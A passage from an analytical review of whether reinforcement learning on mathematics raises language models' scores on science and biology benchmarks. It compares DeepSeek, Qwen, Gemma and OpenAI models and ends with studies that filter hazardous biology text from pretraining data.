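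The 10-point rise probably overstates the improvement in recall. A base model has not been fine-tuned to answer questions, which may explain some of its failures. V3, which had been, scored 24.9%, 5.4 points below R1-Zero. SimpleQA also allows a model to decline to answer, and the score counts only correct answers, so a model that guesses more often will gain a few points without any improvement in knowledge or recall.

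Still, the scores rose in every round of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero scored higher than V3-Base, Dev2 scored 10.4 points higher than Dev1, and R1 scored 5.2 points higher than Dev3. The last round included factual questions among the general requests, so it is weaker evidence that practice on reasoning problems helps. Fine-tuning had less consistent effects. The few thousand examples used for Dev1 lowered the score to 2.3 points below the base model's, while the 800,000 used for Dev3 raised it by 4.8 points.

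The effect did not extend to Chinese. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, V3 scored 68.0%, R1-Zero 66.4% and R1 63.7%. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that DeepSeek devoted more of the training data to Chinese knowledge. V3 may therefore have already been able to recall these facts directly, leaving fewer that thinking could help it recall. If so, reinforcement learning improves factual scores mainly in subjects a model knows less well, which are likely to include specialist biology.

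### Distilled models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples it had used for Dev3, without reinforcement learning. All six were trained on the same examples, so differences between their scores must come from the original models.

| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 33.8% | 28.9% |
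| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 59.1% | 69.7% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | Not disclosed | 49.9% | 9.3% |

The smallest models became good at mathematics but not at science. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored only 9 points above guessing on GPQA. The 7-billion-parameter model solved six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but only matched it on GPQA. Skill in mathematics evidently cannot replace knowledge of science, which a small model has less capacity to store. If mathematics training raises science scores, it should raise them most in large models that already contain the facts.

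The two smallest Qwen models complicate this reading. DeepSeek started them from versions that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, so their knowledge of science may have been poor for their size. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had no such specialization, reached the same GPQA score as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, the model scored 55.0% on GPQA and 47.0% on AIME. Fine-tuning the base model on R1's examples instead produced scores of 62.1% and 72.6%. The 7-point lead on GPQA is only a little more than two standard errors, but the 26-point lead on AIME leaves little doubt that distillation worked better for a model of this size. A developer can therefore greatly improve a model's science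 scores without running reinforcement learning on it, provided that a stronger reasoning model has already written the solutions.

The benefit of reinforcement learning also depended on the base model. In early experiments, Guo and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement on AIME from models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved. The same approach also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, so size was not the only condition. That model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems after reinforcement learning, while the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions solved 7.9%.

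## Experiments that train on mathematics and code alone

R1's training also included science questions, so a cleaner experiment on transfer is to train a base model only on mathematics and then test it on science. Several university teams have done this with open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### A base model trained on 47,000 mathematics problems

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. They trained one copy with GRPO on 47,000 mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Each of the 140 training steps used 512 problems with 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 1.1 million attempts.

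Two other copies learned by imitating a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, on the same problems. The team kept only the solutions that ended in the right answer. One copy imitated long solutions written with Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on, and the other imitated short solutions written with it off. All scores are percentages.

| Version of Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (code) | ACPBench (planning) | HeadQA (health sciences) |
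|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 13.0 | 42.6 | 29.7 | 10.7 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuned on short solutions | 16.0 | 48.7 | 23.5 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuned on long solutions | 52.0 | 55.9 | 21.9 | 68.6 | 34.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7 | 57.7 | 40.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the GPQA score by 15.1 points, more than four standard errors. The training set was mathematical, so neither new science text nor practice on science questions can explain the gain.

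Imitating long mathematics solutions worked almost as well on GPQA, scoring 1.8 points lower, a difference of about half a standard error. This supports the earlier guess about DeepSeek's Dev3, which did well on GPQA after fine-tuning on data that was only 1.3% science. But imitation hurt other abilities more. The model fine-tuned on long solutions got worse at coding, and its score on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. When asked for a resignation email, it wrote thousands of repetitive tokens about the instructions.

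HeadQA is the test closest to biology. Its questions come from certification exams for health specialists and cover medicine, pharmacology, nursing, psychology, biology and chemistry. Reinforcement learning added only 2.6 points, which might suggest that training on mathematics does little to improve scores on a mostly factual exam.

The small gain on HeadQA is weak evidence of how much a chain of thought would help with medical questions, because the models probably didn't write one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and scored HeadQA by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, which involves no chain of thought. Huan and colleagues' scores suggest that they did the same. In their tests, Alibaba's own finished reasoning model, Qwen3-14B in thinking mode, scored 65.0% on GPQA but only 35.2% on HeadQA,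 less than the base model.

Training on a wider range of subjects did raise the HeadQA score. Huan and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner, which another team trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model on questions in mathematics, chemistry, business and other subjects. It scored 44.0% on HeadQA, a gain of 6.4 points. On GPQA it scored 56.1%, about the same as the model trained only on mathematics, even though it solved just 24.4% of the AIME problems. Evidently, a model can reach about the same GPQA score through a large improvement in mathematics or through a smaller one combined with training in other subjects.

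### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarize transfer in a single number. They first calculate a relative gain for each test, which is the new score minus the old score, divided by the old score. The Transferability Index is then

100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on the mathematics tests).

An index of 100 means the other scores rose by the same proportion as the mathematics scores, and a negative index means they fell while the mathematics scores rose. The calculation for the model trained by reinforcement learning is as follows.

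| Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21% |
| Average for mathematics | | | 176% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 35% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 37% |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 511% |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 7% |
| Average for other reasoning | | | 148% |

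The index comes out at about 84, compared with the published 79.6. ACPBench, a planning test, accounts for 87% of the gain outside mathematics. Without ACPBench, the index falls to 15.

The ACPBench gain is also doubtful. Huan and colleagues reported a base model score of 10.7% on the multiple-choice part of the test, which is worse than random guessing unless each question had ten or more options. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same base model and 66.1% for their model trained on mathematics, close to the 65.4% for Huan and colleagues' trained model. Most of the 55-point gain therefore seems to come from an unusually low starting score, perhaps because the grading program could not read the format of the base model's answers.

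The published average for the "other reasoning" tests also needs a correction. Huan and colleagues give 60.0% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but its scores on the four tests average 51.0%. The correction lowers the average gain from 30 points to 21. Without ACPBench, the average gain is 9.5 points.

The index can be misleading even when its inputs are correct, because a small gain in mathematics makes it large. The model fine-tuned on short solutions improved by only 3 points on AIME 2024 and got worse at coding, yet its index is 741.5. The plain 15-point gain on GPQA is easier to interpret.

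### A repeat of the experiment with two base models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models on nearly the same mathematics problems for 200 steps. The models were again Qwen3-14B-Base and, this time, Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. They also trained a version of Qwen with 5,000 coding problems added, and fine-tuned both models on 40,000 of Qwen3-32B's mathematics solutions. In the table, Science is a set of questions from the SciKnowEval benchmark, and ToolUse tests whether a model can call a software tool in the required format. All scores are percentages.

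| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, RL on mathematics | Qwen, RL on mathematics and code | Qwen, fine-tuned | Gemma, before | Gemma, RL on mathematics | Gemma, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Science | 42.2 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| HeadQA | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 |
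| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |

In the second study, fine-tuning Qwen gave almost the same GPQA score as in the first, 56.1% compared with 55.9%. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored only 47.3%, which was 9 points below the fine-tuned model and 10 points below Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning model, despite 60 more training steps. It was also much weaker than their model on AIME 2024, at 33.1% compared with 55.7%. The published settings of the two reinforcement learning runs are nearly identical, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The 15-point gain in the first study is therefore not a typical result of this recipe.

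The size of the gain also depends on the sampling settings. In a separate analysis, Cheng, Huang and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to each GPQA question with slightly more randomness. The base model then scored 36.7% and the model trained on mathematics 46.0%, a gain of 9.3 points instead of 4.9. The new settings lowered the base model's score by almost 6 points and the trained model's by only 1.4. Part of the benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore be that randomness in sampling less often leads the model away from a correct answer. The version trained on mathematics and code scored 45.4% in this larger sample, so there is no sign that adding code helped with science.

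Gemma's scores often moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. Training on mathematics raised Qwen's scores on GPQA, Science and ACPBench but lowered Gemma's on all three. On ToolUse, Qwen lost 8 points and Gemma gained 9. But Gemma's GPQA score fell by only 2.2 points, less than one standard error, and by 0.4 points in the larger sample. Gemma also gained only 2.5 points on AIME 2024, so there was little improvement in mathematics to transfer.

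Some of the losses reflect the format of the responses more than the models' ability. In one ToolUse example, the trained Qwen model made the correct call, then invented further steps and repeated the call, so the grader marked the response wrong. Both fine-tuned models scored 0.0% on Science, although the Qwen version scored 56.1% on GPQA. Cheng, Huang and colleagues limited responses on Science to 4,096 tokens, and the fine-tuned models had learned to write long solutions that probably didn't fit.

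### Choosing among existing strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these mixed results with a simple model of reasoning. A language model first chooses a strategy for answering a question, such as calculating or searching through cases, and then carries it out. To find its chance of success, they take each strategy that can work for that question, multiply the probability of choosing it by the probability of carrying it out correctly, and add up the results. In their account, reinforcement learning on mathematics affects other subjects by changing how likely the language model is to choose each strategy, so it can improve without learning new ones.

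The more similar the model's internal representation of a new question is to those of the training problems, the more the change carries over to that question. A strategy's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by one factor for each training problem. Each factor is the strategy's probability on that training problem after training divided by its probability before, raised to the power of the overlap between that problem and the new question. A training problem with an overlap of 0 has a factor of 1, so it has no effect.

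In an invented example, a mathematics problem and a type of chemistry question have an overlap of 0.5. On the mathematics problem, training raises the probability of calculating from 20% to 80%, a factor of 4, and lowers the probabilities of two other strategies from 40% to 10% each, a factor of 1/4. On the chemistry question, the corresponding factors are √4, or 2, for calculating and √(1/4), or 0.5, for each of the other strategies.

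| Strategy for the chemistry question | Probability before | Factor | Product | Probability after rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate | 30% | 2 | 60 | 63% |
| Recall a fact | 50% | 0.5 | 25 | 26% |
| Compare the answer options | 20% | 0.5 | 10 | 11% |

Suppose the model carries out any suitable strategy correctly 80% of the time. Mathematics training then raises its chance of solving a question that requires calculation from 24% to 51%, and lowers its chance on a question that requires recall from 40% to 21%. The same training can therefore help with a question about reaction yields and hurt on one about the function of a protein, without the model learning or forgetting any chemistry or biology.

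In theory, if training is long and the penalty for changing the model is very weak, the model would keep only the strategies with the most support from the training problems, in the same proportions relative to each other as before. It could then no longer solve questions that need any other strategy.

In this theory, fine-tuning does more harm because it reinforces only the strategies in the example solutions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-32B's solutions suited the smaller Qwen model better than they suited Gemma because the two Qwen models tend to use similar strategies. This would explain why fine-tuning lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 tests outside mathematics but lowered the smaller Qwen model's on only 10.

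To look for such changes, the team had Qwen answer 240 questions, including some from GPQA, 16 times each before training and 16 times each after. Another language model described the strategy in each solution and grouped similar strategies. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, 8 of the base model's solutions used binary search, 6 compared every pair of numbers and 2 used another method. After training, all 16 used binary search.

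About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This does not prove that the strategy was new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts (0.95¹⁶).

Huan and colleagues' analysis of single words also suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model selectively. They checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token that a trained model wrote. In solutions to one mathematical word problem, 15 tokens from the model trained by reinforcement learning changed rank, compared with 390 from a fine-tuned model. Across mathematics problems, the changes after reinforcement learning were concentrated in words that show the direction of an argument, such as "But" and "So".

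Nobody has measured how much mathematics problems overlap with biology questions, so the theory can explain either a rise or a fall in the biology score after the fact but cannot predict which will happen. It also assumes that practice in mathematics does not change how well the model carries out a strategy on a new question. Sprague and colleagues found that chains of thought help mainly with carrying out a plan in mathematics and logic, so the theory may miss an important part of the gain.

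### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses its existing strategies, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts is correct. Yue and colleagues started the debate in 2025 when they found that models trained with reinforcement learning solve more problems than their base models at small N but often fewer at large N.

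The table gives Cheng, Huang and colleagues' results for Qwen, in percent. BoxNet is a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solves.

| Test | Base, pass@1 | RL on mathematics, pass@1 | Base, pass@1024 | RL on mathematics, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

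The two AIME results point in opposite directions, but each depends on only two problems. On AIME 2024, the base model solved one problem 3 times in 1,024 attempts and another once, while the trained model never solved either. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two problems that the base model never did, one of them 24 times and the other once. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

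Pass@N at large N mostly reflects rare successes. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 1,024, this is 64% if p is 0.1% and 95% if p is 0.3%. A tiny shift in p on a few hard questions can therefore change the result, while a rise in p from 20% to 80% on an easier question has no visible effect.

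On GPQA, pass@N at large N does not measure ability, because sixteen random guesses would include the right option on 99% of questions. The base model's pass@16 was 91% and the trained model's was 84%, both worse than guessing. The trained model repeats its answers more, including wrong ones, and on five questions it never picked the right option in 1,024 attempts. The base model's perfect score at N = 1,024 is not evidence that it could have worked out the answers.

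Results also depend on the size of the model and the type of problem. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained two models called Guru on problems from six domains. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter base model did not. On logic puzzles that base models had probably seen little of, both Guru models solved problems that their base models could not solve in the attempts allowed.

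Reinforcement learning can thus make some problems solvable in practice that were not before, whether it creates a strategy or makes a very rare one common. Making a rare but correct line of reasoning common would raise biology scores as much as creating one, because the benchmarks report pass@1. A user who asks a question once also depends on the model's most likely answer.

### Training on chat, code and puzzles

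A gain after mathematics training may not come from the mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in separate runs of 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the type of reward. Training on competition mathematics with automatically checked answers raised the MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on questions from many subjects raised it to 77.6%. Training on ordinary chat requests raised it to 79.2%, even though the reward came from a model that was trained to predict human preferences and was not given the correct answers.

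Mathematics training still had a small advantage on the hardest problems. The average score on three years of AIME exams rose from 7.7% to 14.3% after mathematics training and to 11.7% after chat training. But most of the improvement in mathematics did not require mathematics problems. At this scale, reinforcement learning seems to bring out reasoning that the model had already learned in pretraining, and many kinds of prompts can have this effect.

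On GPQA, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.4% both before and after mathematics training, and 49.0% after chat training. An 8-billion-parameter base model rose from 40.9% to 43.4% after mathematics training and to 47.0% after chat training. These differences are too small to trust, because scores can vary by 5 points between very similar runs. Chat training with 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 prompts gave scores of 49.5%, 44.4% and 49.0%.

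There is less evidence on training with code alone. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the base model and one already trained to follow instructions, on about 12,000 coding problems. The base model's MATH-500 score fell from 56.4% to 50.8%, while the other version's rose from 69.0% to 72.0%. They attribute the fall partly to the rigid format of code solutions, which carried over to other answers and made them hard to read automatically. They tested the models on mathematics, code and puzzles but not on science.

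In the Guru study, Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5, each on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, program simulation and tables. Science, mathematics and code scores rose after training on other domains, but logic, simulation and table scores improved much less unless the model trained on those domains. The researchers think this is because base models read far more mathematics, code and science during pretraining. The results probably overstate transfer a little, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint of each run by its average score on the test tasks.

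The same study compares models trained with and without science questions. The 32-billion-parameter Guru model, whose training data was about 4% science, scored 50.6% on GPQA and 43.6% on a sample of *SuperGPQA*. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused model that another team trained from the same base, scored 55.7% and 46.1%. Each lead is only about one and a half standard errors, but there is no sign that a model needs science questions to do well on these tests. Open-Reasoner-Zero also did better on AIME problems.

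Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found that training on mathematics or code alone brought no benefit in other fields. They started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. The mathematics and code copies both showed statistically significant declines on knowledge tests, which covered medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Even the copy trained on knowledge questions got worse on these tests, although it improved in mathematics.

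This result is weaker evidence against transfer to biology than it appears. The average combines two biomedical tests with three from other fields and gives more weight to tests with more questions. The starting model had already learned to reason from R1's solutions, so the experiment measures only what further training adds. The model is also small and, judging by its low GPQA score in DeepSeek's tests, has probably stored too little science for better reasoning to help much.

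### Science gains and mathematics gains together

The results look less contradictory when the science gains are compared with the mathematics gains. The table shows gains in percentage points for eight models whose reinforcement learning used only mathematics. Huan and colleagues tested three of these models, DAPO-Qwen-32B and two SimpleRL models, which other teams had trained.

| Model | Tested by | Gain on AIME | Gain on GPQA Diamond |
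|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Huan and colleagues | 46.3 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Huan and colleagues | 42.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Cheng, Huang and colleagues | 18.8 | 4.9 |
| SimpleRL-7B | Huan and colleagues | 12.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yin and colleagues | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yin and colleagues | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| SimpleRL-14B | Huan and colleagues | 3.3 | −10.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Cheng, Huang and colleagues | 2.5 | −2.2 |

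The AIME figures are for the 2024 exam, except for Yin and colleagues' models, where they average three years.

The two models that improved by more than 40 points on AIME are also the only ones with a large gain on GPQA. GPQA scores changed little or fell in the models that improved by less than 15 points on mathematics. Eight models are too few to prove a rule, and they come from different studies and differ in size and base model. But the pattern would make sense if the useful skill is sustaining a long and careful chain of thought. Solving many AIME problems requires that skill, and Huan and colleagues allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens during training, compared with only 3,072 in the study by Yin and colleagues.

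If so, several of the failures to transfer occurred because the training was too short or too limited to produce a real reasoning model. These failures are weak evidence about o1, which scored more than 60 points higher than GPT-4o on AIME.

The drop in the SimpleRL models' scores may be partly due to how they were tested. Huan and colleagues measured 29.3% on GPQA for the 7-billion-parameter version, while Cheng, Hao and colleagues measured 36.0% for what appears to be the same model. The base model had scored 37.5%, so using the second figure would shrink the drop from about 8 points to 1.5.

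### Learning how to answer

Reinforcement learning may raise a base model's score just by teaching it to finish an answer and put the result where the grading program checks. Such a gain would look like transfer because these habits help in every subject.

Some base models lack this habit. In Huan and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.4% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, and mathematics training raised the score to only 5.6%. The table above excludes such models. DAPO-Qwen-32B's base model scored 33.8%, 15 points below a smaller model in the same family, so correcting a poor format probably accounts for part of DAPO-Qwen-32B's 18.7-point gain.

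The template, the standard text that surrounds each question, can affect a model's score more than its training does. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles with a fixed template. The trained model scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with that template and 1.8% with the Qwen models' usual one.

Two comparisons help estimate how much of the 15-point gain on GPQA came from learning the answer format. The copy of Qwen3-14B-Base that imitated short solutions had learned to present an answer but had barely improved on AIME, and it scored 48.7% on GPQA. Alibaba's finished version of the model scored 50.8% with thinking turned off. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 57.7%, so format leaves 7 to 9 points of the gain unexplained, or about two standard errors. This estimate is rough because both comparison models may also have learned some reasoning.

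Yin and colleagues found a much smaller effect of format in mathematics. They separated MATH-500 errors caused by faulty reasoning from those where the reasoning was correct but the answer was badly formatted. The base model made formatting errors on 1.8% of problems. Mathematics training cut these errors by 1.2 points and reasoning errors by 7 points, so better formatting accounts for about one-seventh of the gain. The share may be larger on GPQA, where the model has to give the letter of an option after training on problems that end in a number or an expression.

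### From small models to o1

The format effect makes these experiments overstate transfer for frontier models. GPT-4o could already handle the multiple-choice format, so o1 had little to gain from learning it. The 7 to 9 points that remain for Qwen3-14B after removing this effect are a better guide to o1's gain from mathematics training than the full 15.

By contrast, small models and short training probably reduced the gains in these experiments. A 14-billion-parameter model has presumably stored less science than o1, so it has less knowledge to reason with. Huan and colleagues' run generated about 1.1 million attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero, a far larger model. Longer training would probably have helped. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues extended their mathematics run from 200 to 350 steps, scores kept rising by a roughly constant amount for each doubling of computation,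 about 4 points on AIME 2024. The extra steps helped less predictably on coding and planning tests, so this trend may not hold for science.

Another limit is that nearly all of the positive results come from Qwen models. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite earlier work that found these models can improve in mathematics even when the rewards are random. The gain from reinforcement learning depends heavily on a model's pretraining data, and Qwen's may have prepared it unusually well.

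The evidence is weakest for biology. These studies report GPQA as a single score, and few of its questions are about biology, so a 15-point gain could come entirely from physics and chemistry. HeadQA covers biology and medicine, but models were probably scored on it without writing a chain of thought. The experiments therefore make it likely that training on mathematics alone can raise scores in the physical sciences, but the case for biology rests mostly on analogy.

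A direct test would not be hard to run. Comparing Qwen3-14B-Base with Huan and colleagues' mathematics-trained version on the biology questions from *SuperGPQA*, and letting both reason before answering, would show whether a biology score can rise by 5 points or more without further training on biology.

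## Experiments and comparisons that change the pretraining data

The mathematics-only experiments started from one base model and changed its later training. In the comparisons below, the pretraining differs, and the reasoning training is either the same or absent.

### GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training

Among the released models, GPT-4.5 comes closest to isolating the effect of pretraining. OpenAI scaled up pretraining beyond GPT-4o and calls GPT-4.5 its largest and most knowledgeable model. It scored 71.4% on GPQA, according to Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released*.

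The table compares it with GPT-4o and o1. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people, and all scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | Share of o1's lead over GPT-4o that GPT-4.5 closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 50.6 | 71.4 | 77.3 | 78% |
| Virology, 350 questions | 41 | 56 | 59 | 83% |
| PersonQA | 28 | 78 | 55 | More than all of it |

A GPQA score can apparently rise by about 20 points without reasoning training. o1's remaining lead of 6 points is just under two standard errors. GPT-4.5 beat o1 by 23 points on facts about people, and Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* calls the model's improvement on SimpleQA huge.

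o3-mini has the opposite strengths. It scored 76% to 78% on GPQA in Balachandran and colleagues' tests, above GPT-4.5, but 3 points below GPT-4.5 on virology. We would expect this if GPQA depended more on reasoning and the virology test more on stored knowledge, although both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

o1's gain may still have come from reasoning training, since R1-Zero also reached a score in the 70s with the same pretraining as V3.

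GPT-4.5 also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. OpenAI developed new techniques for training larger models on data derived from smaller ones, but it doesn't specify which smaller models it used. If one of them was a reasoning model, GPT-4.5 may have learned some reasoning by distillation, as V3 did from R1. OpenAI ran GPQA's biology questions on GPT-4.5 but left the scores out of the model's system card, so we don't know whether more pretraining helped as much in biology as it did on GPQA overall.

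### How much pretraining a reasoning model's gain is worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts the gain from reasoning into an amount of pretraining. It takes OpenAI's GPT models and fits an S-shaped curve that relates pretraining compute to the score on a benchmark. The curve then gives the compute that an ordinary model would need to match o1. The compute-equivalent gain is

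(compute at which the curve reaches o1's score) / (GPT-4o's pretraining compute).

To match o1 at its high setting on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times as much pretraining. Reasoning training takes far less compute than that. Epoch AI thinks it most likely added less than 20% to the compute of the models in its comparison. For R1, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate of about 20% of the cost of pretraining V3. Based on DeepSeek's own chip hours, the figure for R1-Zero is below 4%.

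The factor of 9 depends heavily on the curve used. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* finds that, above 10²⁴ operations, GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, o1's 26.7-point gain would take about 170 times the compute, or 2.2 tenfold increases (26.7/12).

One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's later models had better data and methods as well as more compute. If the curve is fitted as though compute caused the whole improvement, it overstates the effect of extra compute and therefore underestimates the compute-equivalent gain, a risk Epoch AI itself notes.

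The estimate for Claude is around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. It assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to the reasoning training and half to longer thinking. The two factors multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 for each.

Anthropic's GPQA scores suggest a smaller contribution from training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13 points higher than its predecessor with extended thinking on, but only 3 points higher with it off. Even with extended thinking off, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so longer answers may account for some of those 3 points.

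o1 and a GPT-4o with nine times the pretraining could get the same score but have different abilities. The GPT-4o would have learned many more facts, whereas o1 reached its score largely by other means.

### Models that never read the hazardous text

Researchers can also train two models from scratch, one on the full data and one with the text on a certain subject removed. Because the models differ only in that text, comparing them gives much clearer evidence than comparing two companies' releases.

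O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the whole dataset and the others on versions with documents related to hazardous biology removed. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A looser filter passed those documents to a small classifier and discarded only the ones the classifier flagged.

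The team then measured the effect on two versions of WMDP's biology questions, because a model can score 46% on the original by always picking the longest option. One version drops the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone. In the other, the options are never presented together, and the model's answer is the one it gives the highest probability after adjusting for length. The table gives the range across four combinations of filters, in percent.

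| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, hard-to-guess questions | 43.0 | 34.0 to 36.8 | 25 |
| WMDP biology, options not shown together | 36.3 | 24.4 to 26.8 | About 25 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 to 57.9 | – |

Without the options to compare, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their general scores hardly changed.

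In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents. For one model in each pair, they used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology questions did not fall significantly.

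The filter's effect may grow with the size of the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, and this gap in compute was smaller for smaller models.

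A loss equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in compute is far larger than the 9-fold or 170-fold gain from reasoning. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the loss was measured on predicting text and the gains on answering exam questions. But they suggest that better reasoning could not make up for a subject that is almost absent from the training data.

Two further results from O'Brien and colleagues support this. Training the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text after pretraining did not raise their WMDP scores, so it did not restore the missing knowledge. The same models did well on biology questions when they received a passage that contained the answer, so they could still use the relevant facts when given them. Reinforcement learning on mathematics would have to draw on facts that these models lack.

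None of the three teams trained its filtered models with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Such training would probably do little for their WMDP scores, though a much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related ones in its training data. The experiments therefore show that pretraining data can limit a score, but not how far a strong reasoning model could overcome that limit.

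Developers' filtering of pretraining data complicates comparisons between releases. OpenAI removed what it calls "a highly targeted set" of weapons-related text from GPT-4.5's pretraining data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI also filtered biosecurity text for its open-weight model and has hinted at filtering for GPT-4o. Changing the filter between two models could raise or lower the WMDP score regardless of later training. The effect on GPT-4.5 was probably small, since it still scored 85%.

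### Science and reasoning data before reinforcement learning

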